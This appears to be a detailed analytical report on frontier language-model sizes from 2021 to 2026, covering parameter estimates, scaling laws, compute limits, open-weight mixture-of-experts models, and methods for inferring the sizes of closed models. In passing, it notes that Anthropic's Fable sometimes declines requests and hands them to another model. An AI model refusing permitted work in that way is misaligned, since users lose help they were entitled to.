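Choosing 2021 or 2023 as the peak makes little difference to the growth rate, which is about 4% or 5% either way, but it matters more for the quality of the evidence. The 2021 date relies on a published parameter count, but for a model that was never a leading product. GPT-4 was the leading model of its day, so a peak in 2023 would be a more meaningful sign of a stall, but its count is unconfirmed and its successors' counts are mostly unpublished. The case for 5% is strongest for models with published counts, since for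 frontier models it depends on numbers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not released.

### Descriptions of a linear trend

Some researchers have described recent AI progress as closer to linear than exponential, but they usually mean progress in ability rather than size. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, and argues that it has grown exponentially since 2019. *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, instead fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concludes that the inflection point, where growth is fastest, had already passed. An S-shaped curve is nearly straight around that point, so progress close to it looks linear. The paper also proposes a model that treats reasoning and the base model as separate contributions to ability.

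According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the best score on its capabilities index has also risen roughly linearly, by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Neither this index nor METR's data measures parameters, and a steady rise in ability could come from larger models, better training or longer reasoning.

Published model sizes can't show whether growth this slow is linear or exponential. Growth from 1.6 to just over 2 trillion parameters in five years could come from adding either 5% or about 88 billion parameters each year. The two paths always stay within 1% of each other, while the published counts for V4 Pro alone range from 1.6 to 1.7 trillion, a difference of about 6%.

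## The view that developers shrank their models for economic reasons

Omdia describes frontier models as growing slowly after 2021, but Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thought they had become much smaller. In December 2024 he estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. If models had kept growing as they did from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the largest would have had close to 10 trillion by then. He thought circumstances had caused the reversal, and he didn't expect it to last.

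Both estimates are based on what the companies charged and how fast their models produced text, and Erdil warned that the GPT-4o estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. His evidence from open-weight models is firmer. The two that scored highest at the time on an index combining many benchmarks were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both beat the original GPT-4 overall, though they were less than a tenth of its reported size. This shows that a developer could match GPT-4 with a far smaller model, but not that OpenAI had done so.

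The tenfold drop is also measured in total parameters. GPT-4 was probably a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1, which Erdil counts among the largest frontier models of late 2024, is a dense model that uses all 405 billion of its parameters. Computation per token may therefore have fallen much less than the totals suggest, or in Llama's case not at all.

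### Why a smaller model made sense

Erdil's main explanation is customer demand. Until early 2023, developers chose the model size that reached a given level of ability for the least training compute. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought in far more users than the companies had planned for. A developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time someone uses it, and a larger model costs more to run. With enough users, it is cheaper overall to train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal, a practice called overtraining. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta kept its 70-billion-parameter model the same size and used the extra training compute to train it on more text.

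Developers also used distillation, in which they train a small model to imitate a large one. In the simplest version, the small model trains on high-quality text written by the large one. In more elaborate versions, it also learns from the large model's internal values, or from the probabilities the large model gives to each possible next token. Those probabilities contain more information than the text alone because they show which other tokens would have been nearly as good. Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably both been distilled from larger models. If so, a company's best-selling model can shrink while the largest model it has trained does not, and a chart of released models would not show the difference.

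Another cause was DeepMind's correction of the scaling laws in 2022, which favoured smaller models trained on more text. This can explain why models after GPT-3 were smaller than the earlier laws recommended. It explains the drop after GPT-4 less convincingly, because DeepMind published it a year before GPT-4's release and OpenAI may already have applied it.

Reasoning models made speed more important to developers. A chatbot used to be fast enough if it wrote about as quickly as people read. A reasoning model may write ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees, so an answer of 500 visible tokens takes 5,500. The user would wait 100 seconds for that answer at 55 tokens per second, about the best GPT-4 Turbo managed, and 37 to 55 seconds at GPT-4o's 100 to 150 tokens per second. Smaller models write faster, and Erdil thought the demand for speed had led companies such as OpenAI to shrink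 their models more aggressively.

His last reason is synthetic data, training text written by a model, which lets developers spend more compute on training without adding parameters. Suppose a model writes ten drafts of every passage, a checker keeps the best one, and a new model of the same size trains on it. Writing takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token, so ten drafts take 20, and training on the chosen draft takes another 6. The compute behind each training token rises from 6 operations per parameter to 26, while the model size and the amount of training text stay the same. DeepMind's AlphaGo similarly generated the games it learned from.

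### Which of these causes would last

Erdil argued that developers could make the scaling-law correction only once. He also expected demand to grow more slowly than it had just after GPT-4. Reasoning and synthetic data could still have more effect, because not every company had fully adopted them, but he doubted that very small models could keep improving indefinitely. He expected better chips to favor larger models. He argued that a larger model makes better use of a generous budget for each answer, while a small one may lose track of a long text or miss the patterns that hard problems require.

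His expectation about demand has not held up well. In May 2026 Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Developers were therefore still under pressure to keep models cheap to run three years after GPT-4, and any return to larger models since then has happened despite that pressure.

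### The chip shortage

*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article in the AI publication Transformer, attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and to the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models. Each numbered GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Under the corrected scaling law, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for about ten times as many parameters, so a company that can't afford the larger training run has little reason to build the larger model.

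Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Such a run would have tied up about half the company's chips for three months, which You said "would be pretty irresponsible". OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers, which took 44% of its compute by one estimate, and to run experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

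The same article gives a less favourable calculation, based on GPT-4's reported training run of 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips. The newer H100 is about three times as good, so a run a hundred times larger would take roughly 800,000 H100s for the same period, more than OpenAI had. The two estimates differ partly because GPT-4's training compute is usually put at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which makes the larger run 2 × 10²⁷. On either estimate, OpenAI could not have done the run without giving up a great deal else.

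The chips also had to be in one place, or at least work together as if they were. At the time, only xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis was thought large enough to handle such a run on its own. OpenAI had already met this problem with GPT-4.5, a very large model it released in February 2025. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for the model, so the company had to spread the training over several.

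You thought the old pace was unrealistic in any case. A hundredfold increase every two years requires ten times as much computing capacity each year. Even with three years between models, capacity would have to grow nearly fivefold each year.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably the first GPT model to take less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that this was because improving a model cost less in post-training, the later stages that shape its skills, than in pretraining.

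Until about September 2024, most language models used around a hundred times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the post-training of such a model adds 2% to the total cost, while tripling the pretraining nearly triples it. With the new methods for training reasoning models, tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that these methods allowed a developer to cut pretraining about tenfold for the same performance, reducing the total cost from $202 million to $22 million. It warned that the tenfold figure is rough, rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

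The saving explains how OpenAI could manage with a smaller model, but not why it didn't give GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training to get an even better model. Epoch AI attributes this to a lack of time. The new methods needed a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and training problems that people had yet to write. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released that.

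This differs from Erdil's account, in which the main reason is the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI was unsure how much that cost mattered for GPT-5, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a cheap one. The two accounts are compatible but lead to different expectations about when model sizes will rise. If serving costs keep models small, sizes should rise when chips can run larger models cheaply. If the obstacle was that reasoning training was new, sizes should rise once developers have learned to do that training at scale.

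In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow similarly argues that most frontier models were smaller than GPT-4 because researchers had found they could improve performance for far less money elsewhere in training. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, also thought pretraining was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out. Those gains could not stay cheap for long, because by one estimate the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at a hundredth of the pretraining budget matches it in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

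Anthropic seems to have been economising as well. It said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog. Anthropic added that later models would be much bigger.

### What the loss curves show about the pause

For most of this period, outsiders could only guess how much work had gone into pretraining. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text, measured before reasoning training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded with the equivalent figures for Claude in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

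The figures in the table are from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. The ability score is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The companies measured loss on different texts, so losses can't be compared between companies.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
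| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 points while their pretraining loss hardly changed. The three Claude models gained about 10 points with no change in loss. This strongly supports the claim that developers were getting their improvements from post-training. GPT-4.5, the one model here with clearly better pretraining than OpenAI's other models of the time, still scored below o3.

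The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If Erdil's sizes are right, OpenAI reached roughly the same loss with a fraction of the parameters, using its better methods to make models cheaper rather than to strengthen their pretraining. The comparison with GPT-4 is the least certain part of this evidence, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart of losses may not correct for that. The test set is also small.

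In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A pause in model growth followed by a return to larger models would produce this pattern, but so would better data or training methods at a constant model size.

### How the forecasts turned out

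Erdil expected next-generation models in the first half of 2025 and gave an 80% probability that most of them would have more parameters than GPT-4. The table lists the main candidates.

| Model | Released or announced | Total parameters | Above 1.8 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | undisclosed | probably |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | undisclosed | unknown |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 | nearly 2 trillion | yes, narrowly |
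| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | undisclosed | unknown |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 2.9 trillion, implied by Stanford HAI | yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | undisclosed | probably not |

The entry for GPT-4.5 is based on its price. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens, ten times as much as for GPT-4o and two and a half times as much as for the original GPT-4. The entry for GPT-5 is a guess based on its reduced training and on its successors. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), a series of estimates on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov thinks the pretrained model behind GPT-4o was probably also the basis for o3 and later GPT-5.1. The nearly identical losses of GPT-4o and o3 are consistent with those two sharing a pretrained model.

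A majority of the six is four, so Erdil was right only if Google's or Anthropic's model also passed 1.8 trillion parameters. Neither company has disclosed its model's size, and GPT-4's size is also unconfirmed, so the forecast can't be scored. But his 80% probability looks too high, especially as GPT-5 was one of the models he named as likely to match or exceed GPT-4.

Erdil also gave a 60% probability that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation appeared, a period that ends around the middle of 2028. A tenfold increase from Grok 4's implied size would be 29 trillion parameters. Nesov estimates that Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the largest models of 2026, has about 10 trillion. If that is roughly right, growth is still less than tenfold.

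Nesov nevertheless expects models of 240 trillion parameters in 2028, well above the limit. He and Erdil disagree largely about cost. Erdil calculated that a GPT-4 scaled up to 100 trillion parameters would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens on 2024 chips. He thought this approached the cost of hiring a person, and that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasoned for longer. Nesov puts the price of the 240-trillion-parameter model at about $165 per million tokens, assuming newer chips and a much sparser design, with only 7.9 trillion parameters active for each token. If companies keep their model sizes secret, it may still be unclear in two years whether his forecast was right.

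You's estimate that no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would come before 2027 has been more accurate. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). backslashN wrote in a LessWrong discussion of the disclosure that the figure includes post-training (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

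"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and the largest models are the most likely ones. Nesov had earlier estimated 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos 5, which would have proved You wrong. In his reply to backslashN, he uses about 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5, a model of the same class, and guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a run that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. Those numbers would make You right by a few weeks, at least for Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and xAI have not published comparable figures. Some people suggest that xAI reached 10²⁷ as early as 2025, though other estimates put its largest run closer to 10²⁶.

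You's forecast may have come true for a different reason from the one he gave. He expected a chip shortage to delay the largest training runs, but that shortage has eased. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and by late 2025 You himself thought OpenAI might already have brought a million GPUs online. Yet Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models below 10²⁶ FLOP. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes this to training methods improving so quickly that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

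## The view that growth resumed in 2026

Erdil expected developers to return to larger models, and the makers of open-weight models have done so. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. That fourfold increase in 19 months is a doubling about every nine months, close to the ten-month doubling between GPT-3 and GPT-4, if GPT-4's leaked size is right. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article on the Alibaba model that followed K3 in August, says, "Open models are getting larger and more capable." It is harder to tell whether the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have grown in the same way.

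### Open-weight models with published sizes

Most of the parameter counts below come from the developers' own model cards and technical reports. Those for Mistral Large 4 come from Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Those for DeepSeek-V3 come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which describes R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3.

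| Model | Developer's country | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | China | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | China | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 25 |
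| A.X K2 | South Korea | August 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 21 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 20 |

Readers can check the largest parameter counts against the models' published dimensions. Alibaba's Hugging Face model card, *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, lists 92 layers with 512 experts each. If each expert has the usual three weight matrices, each 8,192 by 2,048 here, it holds about 50 million parameters, and all the experts together hold 2.37 trillion. Moonshot's Hugging Face card, *Kimi K3*, lists more but smaller experts, with 896 in each of 92 layers. The same calculation gives them a total of 2.72 trillion parameters.

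In its July 2026 launch post, Kimi (2026) wrote that its models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. This matches the table, where K2 held the record from July 2025 until DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026. Alibaba had passed a trillion parameters in September 2025 with Qwen3-Max, a closed model. It launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026). Qwen3.8-Max is the first of Alibaba's Max models with open weights.

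The evidence is weaker outside China. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral published the model's weights in late October, but Large 4 only matched the size Kimi K2 had reached fifteen months earlier. It does show that such models now take much less chip time to train. Mistral used 4,000 NVIDIA chips for roughly two months, about a tenth of the chip time reported for GPT-4, though the chips were much faster.

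K3 set a size record for open-weight models, but perhaps not for all models. In November 2025 Elon Musk said that xAI's next model, Grok 5, would have 6 trillion parameters. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), this was twice the size of the model underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4. Grok 4, which xAI released a year before K3, would therefore have about 3 trillion parameters, in line with the 2.9 trillion implied by Stanford HAI. Open-weight developers may have been catching up with a size that at least one American company had already reached.

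The increase also looks modest over a longer period. K3 has 75% more parameters than Google's Switch-C of January 2021, an increase of 11% a year. Omdia's estimate of 5%, made before K3 came out, now looks too low for models with published counts, but 11% a year is still very slow compared with growth from 2018 to 2021.

### Why Chinese developers build large but sparse models

Moonshot explained its reasons in its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, summarises them. A developer can spend compute on a larger model and more data, or on reinforcement learning and longer answers. Open-weight developers had recently put most of their effort into reinforcement learning and longer answers, while their models stayed near one trillion parameters. Moonshot expected that if developers kept improving post-training but left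 base models the same size, open models would become more alike and fall further behind the best closed ones. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives much the same account.

Moonshot was explaining its own product, but DeepSeek's tests partly support its explanation. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the smaller Flash model performs about as well as Pro on reasoning when it can write more tokens before answering. Flash still trails Pro on factual knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to Flash's smaller size, and on the hardest agent tasks. Longer reasoning can make up for some of the missing parameters, but it can't supply facts the model never stored.

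Competition and money also contributed to the growth. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) describes Chinese companies trying to close the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, helped by lower costs and eager investors. It cites a report by the brokerage Donghai Securities, which found that developers were moving quickly from the smaller general models of 2023 and 2024 to trillion-parameter models that run on Chinese chips and can process a million tokens at once.

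Developers keep active parameters low because these largely determine the computation per token. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), so by the usual rule its pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model with a trillion parameters would have needed 31 times as much for the same text, or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the 10²⁶ FLOP that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. Having fewer active parameters also reduces, in the same proportion, most of the computation for each token the model later generates for customers.

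The developer of the South Korean model A.X K2 added capacity without increasing the computation needed for each token. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the number of experts available in each expert layer from 192 in the model's predecessor to 256, which increased the total number of parameters but left 33 billion active.

Chinese developers also reduced the computation needed for attention, which would otherwise make up most of the total when a model reads very long texts. V4 Pro has more active parameters than V3.2, but with a million tokens of context it needs only 27% as much computation per token and a tenth as much memory to keep track of earlier text. Moonshot replaced three quarters of K3's standard attention layers with a more efficient kind. These savings presumably made larger models easier to afford.

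Sparsity does not reduce the number of parameters a company has to store. K3's parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, which newer chips with more memory have made practical. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 connected chips, and NVIDIA describes Qwen3.8-Max as needing data-centre-scale hardware. Shortly after K3's launch, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it was short of compute. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* points out that, unlike R1, K3 was not priced as a cheap substitute for American models.

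### Larger models that companies have announced

Some developers have described models close to or well above K3's size, but most were still planned or in training when announced.

| Model | Announced or reported | Total parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | April 2025 | nearly 2 trillion | never released |
| Grok 5 (xAI) | November 2025 | 6 trillion | unreleased in early December 2026 |
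| Unnamed xAI model | April 2026 | 10 trillion | in training when announced |
| Grok V9-Medium (xAI) | June 2026 | 1.5 trillion | training finished, release planned for mid-June |
| Unnamed MiniMax model | July 2026 | 2.7 trillion | open release planned for as early as the third quarter |

xAI's plans would make the largest difference. In April 2026 Musk said the company was training seven models at its Colossus II data centre, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He didn't say which would become Grok 5. The model was originally due in the first quarter of 2026, but in November Musk suggested it might need another two or three months. Its final size, active parameters and training compute are all unpublished.

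A shortage of chips may not be the main reason for the delay. According to 凤凰网, filings by Musk's company SpaceX show that Colossus II also supplies computing power to Anthropic, under agreements covering about 325,000 GPUs. Musk has said that his engineers spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training and running models.

xAI's smaller models fit Erdil's account better. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reports that Grok V9-Medium, with 1.5 trillion parameters, was about three times as large as the model xAI was then offering to customers. That puts the earlier model at around 500 billion, a sixth of the size Musk's statement implies for Grok 4. If both figures are right, xAI switched to a much smaller model and then began to increase the size again, without yet returning to where it had been.

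Behemoth shows why announcements shouldn't be counted as growth. Meta presented it in April 2025 while still training it, with 288 billion active parameters, nearly three times as many as K3. Meta used it to help train a smaller Llama 4 model but never released it. The evidence for the MiniMax figure is even weaker, since *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026) repeats another publication's report about a model still in development. Eight days later, Moonshot announced K3, which was slightly larger than the planned MiniMax model.

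### The indirect evidence on Claude Mythos and GPT-6

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the sizes of their 2026 models. Chang writes that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable are "estimated to have trillions of parameters", but does not say who made the estimate. Nesov estimates that Mythos has about 10 trillion, and GPT-6 is rumoured to be the same size. The case that these models are much larger than their predecessors therefore depends on what they can do, what they cost and how the companies released them.

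Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos, was a clear improvement on Claude Opus 4.8. In results Moonshot published alongside K3's, Fable scored 86.6 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, compared with 66.7 for Opus 4.8. On DeepSWE, another programming test, Fable scored 70 and Opus 4.8 scored 59. These results may understate the difference, because Fable sometimes declines a request and passes it to Opus 4.8. For OpenAI, the best evidence of growth is Cotra and Denain's calculation that pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026, though larger models are only one possible cause.

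Fable's size is hard to infer from its scores because K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is not far behind. K3 scores 81.2 on FrontierSWE and 67.5 on DeepSWE. Moonshot acknowledges that users will notice a larger gap than the tests suggest. Even so, a model of roughly K3's size with somewhat better training could plausibly match Fable's results, so those results don't require close to 10 trillion parameters.

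Cost also gives this view some support. On Moonshot's internal programming test, Fable cost about 2.6 times as much as K3 and scored at most four points higher, according to genaiassembling. More active parameters could explain the extra cost, but so could a higher profit margin or longer answers. GPT-4.5's price was better evidence of size because it was well over ten times GPT-4o's, a difference that margins can't easily explain.

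The restrictions on Mythos are the weakest evidence about its size. Anthropic initially offered Mythos only to selected organisations because the model could find and exploit software flaws. In June 2026 the company suspended global access to both Mythos and Fable after the US government imposed export controls. A smaller model with the same abilities would have raised the same concerns. A company might also limit access because it has too few chips to serve a very large model, but Anthropic did not give that reason.

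### The reply from those who see a plateau

One argument that growth has stalled is that much smaller models come close to the largest on many tests. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, has fewer than a trillion parameters, so K3 is at least roughly three times as large. The scores in the table come from K3's model card.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.2 | 93.5 |
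| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| OfficeQA Pro (questions about a large set of documents) | 41.4 | 63.3 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 46.2 | 67.5 |
| SWE-Marathon (long programming projects) | 13.0 | 42.0 |

The two models score close together on the tests where both exceed 80 and far apart on the harder ones, so part of their apparent closeness comes from the tests. GPQA Diamond hardly distinguishes strong models any more. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max scored 92.4 and 92.6 on it, but 21.6 and 56.6 on DeepSWE. The wide gaps between GLM-5.2 and K3 don't isolate the effect of size, because their developers used different data and training methods. Moonshot estimates that better design and training made K3 use compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2.

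*K2-Horizon* (2026) makes a similar comparison among smaller models. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Compared with four open-weight models of 428 billion to 975 billion parameters, it came first on two tests and second on eight more. This suggests that a developer can match models about twice as large in total size, but the comparison includes no model above a trillion parameters.

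Zhipu's GLM-5.4, released in early December 2026, may be a better example. It passes each token through some of its layers more than once, which adds computation without adding parameters. With 750 billion parameters, it reportedly performs as well as models with 2 or 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm that, developers will have less reason to pay for the memory that a model like K3 needs.

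The other objection is that adding experts the model rarely uses is a different kind of growth from the one that led to GPT-3. Mistral Large 4, for example, has eight times as many parameters as the dense Mistral Large 2 of 2024 but uses 60% fewer for each token. Similarly, between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, the record total parameter count for open-weight models rose by half while the number of active parameters fell slightly.

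This describes 2025 better than 2026. From Moonshot's K2 to K3, total parameters grew 2.8-fold and active parameters 3.3-fold, so the model became slightly less sparse. Qwen3.8-Max is similar, with 95 billion active parameters. But both started from a low base. K3 still uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-3 did in 2020, and about a quarter as many as Llama 3.1.

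## How large the undisclosed models are, and what that does to the trend

Outsiders estimate the sizes of closed models from what the models cost, how fast they generate text, how much factual knowledge they contain and how much compute was used to train them. The estimates vary widely. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two analyses of the same test results gave 9.7 trillion and about 1.5 trillion parameters. GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion according to a leak, so OpenAI's models have since grown more than fivefold if the higher estimate is right, or shrunk slightly if the lower one is.

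### Price and speed

To generate one token, a model's chips must read every parameter that the token uses from memory. A dense model with 200 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, so generating 100 tokens per second requires reading 20 terabytes per second. One NVIDIA H200 chip reads about 4.8 terabytes per second, so the model needs at least five of them. A dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters would need at least 38 for the same speed, and chips lose more time communicating with one another as their number grows.

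Providers spread the cost by serving many users at once, since a single reading of the parameters can serve them all. Larger groups make each token cheaper but slow down each user's output, so every model can run at a range of prices and speeds. Erdil calculated this range for GPT-4 and for scaled-down copies of it, assuming H200 chips at $3 an hour, and looked for the copy that matched GPT-4o. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, compared with $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $60 for the original GPT-4, and GPT-4o was at least twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo in most cases. Allowing for some profit, Erdil found that the best match was a copy about an eighth of GPT-4's size. An eighth of 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion, which Erdil rounds to about 200 billion.

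Erdil's figure of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is closer to a guess. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens and served the model at about 60 tokens per second. At that price and speed, a company with a very efficient setup might just break even on a model as large as GPT-4. Erdil assumed that Anthropic was making a good profit, which would require a smaller model. He also noted that Sonnet hardly slowed down when given 100,000 tokens of text.

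Any error in GPT-4's leaked size carries over to both estimates. They also depend on profit margins, the chips used and how many bits the companies stored per parameter, all of which are secret. A provider can speed up a large model with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. An outsider who didn't know about this would underestimate the large model's size.

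A bigger problem is that price and speed depend more on active parameters than on total ones. In a mixture-of-experts model, different tokens use different experts, so when the model processes many users' tokens together, the chips read most of its parameters. But a larger model is spread across more chips, which read their shares at the same time, so extra experts add little time per token.

GPT-4o's price and speed are decent evidence that it has fewer active parameters than GPT-4, but weaker evidence that it has fewer in total. Outsiders often assume that GPT-4 used about 225 billion parameters for each token, an eighth of its total. A model an eighth of the size, with the same ratio, would have 28 billion active parameters and 225 billion in total. But a model with 28 billion active parameters and 30 times as many in total, a ratio typical of recent Chinese open-weight models, would have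 about 840 billion in total and could sell at a similar price.

Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Mythos 5, twice what it charges for Claude Opus 4.6. If its margins and chips are similar for both, Mythos 5 has roughly twice as many active parameters, but its total parameter count could be the same or ten times as large.

### Knowledge of obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's total parameters using facts that the model must have stored because it can't work them out, such as the year an obscure museum opened. Even if a model can narrow the date to about 500 plausible years, it needs another 9 bits of information to identify the exact one. Earlier research suggests that models can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so each such fact needs the capacity of roughly two to five parameters.

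Li assembled 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty. An AI model wrote most of the easy ones. The harder ones come from the public database Wikidata and from records of computer scientists, and might ask for a little-known researcher's subfield and one of their papers. Six reference models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, set the first six levels. A question belongs to a level if that level's model answers it correctly and the next one down doesn't. The seventh level holds the questions that all six got wrong.

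Li then plotted the scores of open-weight models against their known sizes, with size on a logarithmic scale, and fitted a line. Li estimated a closed model's size by finding the point on the line that matched its score. In the first version of the study, from April 2026, the line was fitted to 89 models and gave estimates of 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. The largest of the 89 models had 1.6 trillion parameters, so the estimate for GPT-5.5 was about six times the size of the largest model Li could check it against.

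Two outside researchers reran the analysis and found two serious problems, one of them in the scoring. Each wrong answer subtracted a point, so a model that guessed badly could have a negative score for a whole level. The paper said that these negative scores counted, but the code replaced them with zero. This mainly raised the scores of small models, which guess more and refuse less, so it made the line less steep. On the original line, a model that scored ten percentage points higher had to be nearly five times as large. Without the replacement, it had to be only 2.3 times as large.

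The researchers also flagged 131 of the questions, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong. For example, a quarter of the questions about computer scientists gave a name that several researchers share. Correcting the scoring and the questions reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters (90% range 0.26 to 8.3 trillion), with most of the drop coming from the scoring.

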